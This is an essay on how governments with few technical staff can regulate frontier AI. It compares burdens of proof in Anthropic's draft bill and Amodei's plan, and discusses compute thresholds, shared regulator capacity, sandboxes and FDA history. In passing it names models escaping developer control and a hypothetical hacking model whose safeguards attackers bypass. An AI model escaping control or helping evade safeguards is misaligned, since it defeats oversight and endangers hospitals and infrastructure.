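A government that cannot hire enough testers can choose rules that need fewer of them. Many governments have done this by banning harmful uses of AI instead of dangerous abilities. Schwab and colleagues found that prohibitions in the twenty jurisdictions they studied address what someone does with an AI system nearly four times as often as what a system can do. A prosecutor can prove that a criminal broke into a hospital's network without testing the model he used. But a ban on use can be enforced only after the break-in. A government that wants to block a model capable of such hacking before its release has to decide who must prove what about the model.

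### Who has to prove what

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that, to block a model, the Department of Commerce would have to convince a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators, as Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*.

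Six weeks later Anthropic's chief executive published an outline for a much more demanding law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles, which Parekh (2026) summarises in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever a frontier model began training or internal use, as well as at release.
2. The government or licensed private testers would test the model, with the power to block its training or release.
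3. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies.
4. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one.
5. Models that reached certain levels of capability could not go further without matching improvements in safety and security.

The fifth principle moves much of the burden of proof to the developer, though how much would depend on the evidence the final law required.

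#### The hacking model under both systems

Suppose an evaluator finds that a persistent attacker can get round the hacking model's safeguards within a day, and the developer plans to release the model in a month.

Under the draft bill, the evaluator would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk. The department would then need engineers who could repeat the break-in, analysts who could estimate how many hospitals and power companies were vulnerable, and lawyers who could defend the case against the developer's experts. The link to $1 billion in damage would be the hardest to prove, because nobody has used the model in an attack yet. A judge could accept that the safeguards fail and still find that no attack is imminent.

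Under Amodei's plan, officials would already have the developer's risk assessment from before training. They could tell the developer that its safeguards did not match the model's abilities and block the release until it fixed this. Their engineers would still have to judge the developer's evidence but would not have to predict a particular attack.

| | Anthropic's draft bill | Amodei's plan |
|---|---|---|
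| Who tests the model | An evaluator that the developer chooses and may pay | The government or a licensed tester, with others working inside the company |
| What it takes to stop the release | A court order, based on the government's own case | A decision that safety has not kept up with capability |
| What happens if the evidence is unclear | The release goes ahead | The model probably stays blocked |
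| Staff the government needs most | Litigators, expert witnesses and engineers for each case | Engineers to review every frontier model, and people to license testers |

The draft bill does not necessarily need fewer staff than a system that reviews every model. If reviewing a developer's evidence took six person-months, reviewing twenty models a year would occupy ten people full-time. If a court case took fifteen people four months, two cases a year would also occupy ten people full-time. A government that expected more than two cases a year would need fewer staff if it reviewed every model instead.

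The two designs differ more in what happens when staff run short. Under the draft bill, if three models worry Commerce and it can prepare only one case, two dangerous models may go on sale. Under Amodei's plan, if reviewers can finish only fifteen of twenty models, the other five have to wait, and most are probably safe. Their developers then have a strong reason to ask Congress for more reviewers.

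A deadline can weaken a requirement for pre-release evaluation if the regulator lacks the capacity to meet it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, examined a proposal under which CAISI would evaluate frontier models before release but could not block them. If CAISI did not finish in time, the developer could release the model anyway. The institute concluded that the requirement would bind only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". It also suggested that, with only about five frontier laboratories, a government-run assessment might be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors.

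The right default depends on what a mistake would cost. If the hacking model carries a 2 per cent chance of an attack that does $20 billion in damage, the expected loss is $400 million, and a delay that costs $100 million would be worth it. If the worst plausible attack would do $1 billion in damage, the expected loss is only $20 million, and the same delay would cost more than it saved. This is a reason to put the burden on developers only for models at or near the frontier, as Amodei proposes.

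### The objections to both proposals

The draft bill angered many people who want stricter rules. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the court would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public. The draft did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model on sale. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators, who would need no licence, would compete to offer the least demanding audits at the lowest price.

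Hashim adds that Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules. He thinks the draft is weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from July 2026, although he says the draft has better provisions on security and on models that escape containment.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, defended the court's role. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* as saying that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse. Cimino compared the procedure to how courts handle urgent workplace dangers, and accepted that the bar must not be so high that the government never uses the power. Anthropic had reason to worry about abuse after the June order against two of its models.

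Mowshowitz replies that ordinary workplace dangers are a poor comparison, because some AI accidents could be irreversible. He wants the government to be able to block a model first and defend the decision in court soon afterwards. That seems the better design for a regulator with few staff. If the order lapsed after thirty days unless a court extended it, the regulator would need only a small team at the start, and the deadline would limit how long an unjustified block could last.

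David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made a different complaint about Amodei's plan, calling it "regulatory capture", according to Axios. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) raises the same suspicion. Sacks had already argued in September that safety was the developers' own job, as CBS News reported in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the plan had "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

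Some people who favour regulation also distrust the AI companies proposing it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's first essay on the subject in September, Karpf (2026) noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) wants the government to regulate AI without leaving the design of the rules to Anthropic and OpenAI.

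Several features of the plan fit badly with the charge of regulatory capture. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so small start-ups would be exempt. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that states should be free to go further in most areas and that obeying the law should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company trying to shut out its rivals would gain little from either. But a new competitor could still struggle when it reached the frontier, because it would suddenly need safety teams as good as Anthropic's.

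The October draft is stronger evidence of self-interest, since it would have let the company choose its own evaluator and made a block difficult. The charge of self-interest would become much more plausible if officials lacked the expertise to write the tests under Amodei's plan and copied Anthropic's.

Karpf also rejected Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators with bank supervisors, arguing in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors are effective only because serious government penalties back them up. The November plan partly addresses this objection by adding a legal power to block models.

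### Thresholds that are cheap to apply

A regulator can also save staff time by using a simple threshold for training compute to decide which models deserve attention. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 uses 10²⁶. An official can apply either threshold with a few lines of arithmetic. The developer can predict the figure before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model.

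Suppose companies train a hundred general-purpose models in a year. At 40 person-months each, the low end of the earlier estimate, fully evaluating all of them would occupy 333 people for a year. If only the fifteen models that crossed the compute threshold got a full evaluation, fifty people would be enough. But if five of the hundred were dangerous and one of them fell below the threshold, the regulator would never examine it.

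Such misses become more common as training methods improve. If the computing needed to reach a given level of ability fell by a factor of three each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in about two years, well below California's threshold. A developer can also make a small model more capable by training it on a stronger model's outputs, or improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer, and neither adds much to the count of training operations. Cheaper chips will also bring more ordinary models over the threshold, so the regulator will have more harmless models to review.

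Some lawmakers add a test of the company's size. Anthropic (2026) proposed in its Advanced AI Framework that rules cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Like SB 53's revenue test, this spares small companies the paperwork but could miss a small developer that has a dangerous model. Anthropic acknowledged that a threshold based on capabilities might make more sense over time.

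A capability threshold measures danger better than a compute threshold, but applying it requires testing each model. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that regulators should use training compute as a first filter and base decisions about safeguards on closer study. The AI Act partly works this way. The Commission can place a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations in the highest tier, and a developer above the threshold can argue that its model does not belong there. Deciding these cases takes expertise, but only for the few models in dispute.

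A compute threshold also affects which countries count as having a frontier developer. France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere both train general-purpose models, but Schwab and colleagues did not count them as frontier developers because, on published estimates, neither had trained a model with 10²⁶ operations.

### Sharing staff and knowledge

Twelve regulators might each need a specialist in AI hacking for one month a year. If each hired its own, each specialist would spend the other eleven months on other work. One shared specialist could serve all twelve, provided no two regulators needed her at the same time.

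Britain considered a version of this in 2022, when the government's Office for AI commissioned the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, to look into it. Aitken and colleagues interviewed staff at large and small regulators and found that many regulators were at an early stage. They lacked skills and money, and coordinated too little. Existing joint groups included only some regulators and had no dependable funding.

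Aitken and colleagues proposed an AI and Regulation Common Capacity Hub at a politically independent institution. It would train staff, build shared AI tools, look for gaps between regulators' remits and help them exchange staff. Regulators would join voluntarily, and the hub would have to be useful to both small and large ones. Voluntary membership protects each regulator's independence, but under it a regulator with good engineers may see little reason to lend them.

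The hub does not seem to have opened in that form. In February 2024 the government announced £10 million to help regulators develop AI skills and tools. That April the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, whose four members regulate competition, communications, data protection and financial conduct, began a trial of a joint advice service. A company with a product that raised questions for several of them could get one coordinated answer. The service helped such companies more than it helped small regulators outside the forum that had no AI engineers.

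Britain has had a central pool of testers at UK AISI since 2023, who mainly test frontier models. A medicines regulator could learn from them how a model behaves under attack, but it would still need its own staff to judge whether a diagnostic product built on that model was safe for patients.

#### Sandboxes in 27 countries

The AI Act calls for national authorities to share knowledge and interpret the law in the same way. As passed, it gave each member state until 2 August 2026 to set up a regulatory sandbox for supervised tests of AI systems. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) covers the plans of all 27 states as of June 2025.

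Sandboxes take a lot of staff time for each company they help. Under the Act, authorities have to offer broad access, keep up with demand and give priority to small companies. They also have to advise companies on the same rules they later enforce. A small authority could spend months helping five companies while hundreds more waited for a reply to a simple question. Ahern notes that advice centres can reach far more small companies, and more quickly.

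Different authorities may also give different answers. One might tell the maker of a hiring tool that its test for bias is good enough, while another might require a stricter one. Companies would have a reason to apply to the more lenient authority, a practice Ahern calls sandbox arbitrage. She wants the Commission and the AI Board, where member states' representatives meet, to issue common rules and guidance, while the sandboxes stay national. Writing that guidance takes expert time in Brussels, but it saves 27 authorities from working out the same answer separately.

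Companies may choose not to join a sandbox. A sandbox cannot relax the Act's rules for a participant, and completing one does not create a legal presumption that the product complies. Following an official technical standard does create that presumption, so a company may prefer that route and avoid showing its unfinished product to a regulator. The authority would then lose the chance to learn from the company.

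#### Sharing across borders

Ten members, including Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, launched an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members run tests together and compare methods. In one exercise, led by Singapore, they tested two models in ten languages, which few institutes could have done well alone. The network adds to its members' expertise but not to their authority, because it cannot make a developer provide or fix a model.

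Finland and Norway's initiative for a monitoring body faces a similar limit. Neither country hosts a frontier developer, so the body would depend on companies or other governments for non-public information. Global coordination is similarly blocked as long as private firms hold the data on what models can do and international institutions have no enforcement powers, according to Chatham House research summarised by Schwab and colleagues. The researchers expect this to change only after a cross-border crisis, and then only where there are existing institutions to build on.

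Governments and companies have still agreed to share some information. On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The alerts may be the most useful part for a small country, because it could warn its hospitals about a dangerous model without having tested the model itself.

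### Powers first or expertise first

The EU gave its AI Office legal powers while the office was still building its technical team. Britain built an expert institute but has not given it legal powers.

The EU phased in its approach, with developers' duties taking effect a year before the Commission's enforcement powers. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* describes how OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office during that year. A legal duty with a known enforcement date may therefore lead companies to share information before the regulator can punish anyone. But OpenAI also disclosed the incident to the public, so it might have told the office anyway.

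Powers also give an agency a reason to hire and engineers a reason to join, because the engineers' findings can change what a company does. But an inexperienced agency might use its powers badly. If its first large case rested on a flawed test and a court threw it out, other developers would learn that they could resist. The court's reasoning might also restrict the agency long after it had hired better testers.

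An agency that builds expertise before it gets legal powers can make its early mistakes in private, and developers have less reason to treat it as an opponent. UK AISI has learned which tests are informative and how companies respond to bad news. If Parliament gave it powers, it could probably use them well within months. But a government may never grant those powers. In Britain, the institute's good relations with developers may have weakened the case for a law, since ministers could point to the testing already taking place.

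#### How the FDA grew

The US Food and Drug Administration alternately gained expertise and powers. Harvey Wiley's chemists at the Department of Agriculture studied adulterated food for more than twenty years before Congress, in 1906, gave them a law to enforce. The law let them act against mislabelled medicines, but only after the medicines were on the market and only if the government could prove its case.

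In 1937 a medicine dissolved in a poisonous solvent killed more than a hundred people. The FDA could seize it only because the label called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. Congress responded in 1938 by making companies submit evidence that a new drug was safe. If the FDA did not object within sixty days, the company could start selling the drug, so the law had the same weakness as the proposal for CAISI.

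Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, showed in 1960 and 1961 how long an expert could delay a drug under that law. She repeatedly found a company's evidence for the sedative thalidomide incomplete, and each time the company had to submit more and the review period restarted. Doctors in other countries then discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval and required companies to prove that drugs worked.

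The FDA did not have enough people to check whether thousands of older drugs worked, so it enlisted the National Academy of Sciences to review them. Slow reviews later became a serious complaint, and in 1992 drug companies agreed to pay fees that funded more reviewers.

This history supports giving an agency some power early, since Kelsey needed the right to demand evidence as well as the knowledge to criticise it. It is a poor guide to timing, though, because frontier developers replace their models within months. The FDA took 56 years to get from its first drug law to full approval powers, and Congress strengthened the law mainly after disasters.

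Legislators could write the sequence into one law. Duties to keep records and report incidents could start immediately, powers to demand access a year later and powers to block a year after that. Fixed dates are safer than a condition such as "once the agency has a hundred evaluators", because a minister who disliked a power could stop it from taking effect by keeping staff below that number. But the powers may then start before the agency has enough staff to use them, so the law should also fund recruitment.

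### The case for regulating less

A government with a weak agency could reasonably decide to regulate less. Amodei sets out two arguments for restraint. The economist Friedrich Hayek observed that regulators often lack the information to judge complicated trade-offs well, so their rules can be burdensome and ineffective. The "Collingridge dilemma" is that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Amodei thinks these problems were serious for AI in 2023 and 2024, when nobody knew how best to test for the main dangers and a law might have produced much pointless compliance work.

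Countries without a frontier developer have a further reason to hold back. Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues set out to test, thinks these countries' attempts to constrain frontier developers are now counterproductive. He thinks they should instead govern how people use AI, which they have more control over.

The argument for regulatory restraint depends heavily on how rare dangerous models are, and people disagree about that more than about an agency's competence. An agency that tests poorly might catch only half of dangerous models and wrongly delay one safe model in five, at a cost of $100 million per delay. If it tests twenty models a year and one would cause a disaster, it prevents half a disaster a year on average and causes 3.8 needless delays, which cost $380 million. The agency is then worth having if a disaster would cost more than $760 million. If only one model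 in a thousand would cause a disaster, the disaster would have to cost more than about $40 billion to justify the agency.

There is now more evidence of danger than in 2023. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* cites the company's Claude Mythos Preview model, which found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic had an interest in advertising its model's abilities, but the break-ins during tests in the summer of 2026 are also evidence of danger.

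The Collingridge dilemma is also an argument against waiting, because a technology becomes harder to control once people depend on it. And an agency that handles no cases will learn little, so it may be no more capable in five years.

A government that can hire only ten specialists could choose rules that ten people can enforce. It could require frontier developers to keep a copy of each model version they test, log every incident and give thirty days' notice before a release. The team could check that companies had done these things, and investigate one or two models a year in depth. If the government later hired fifty more specialists, the new staff would have years of records to work with.
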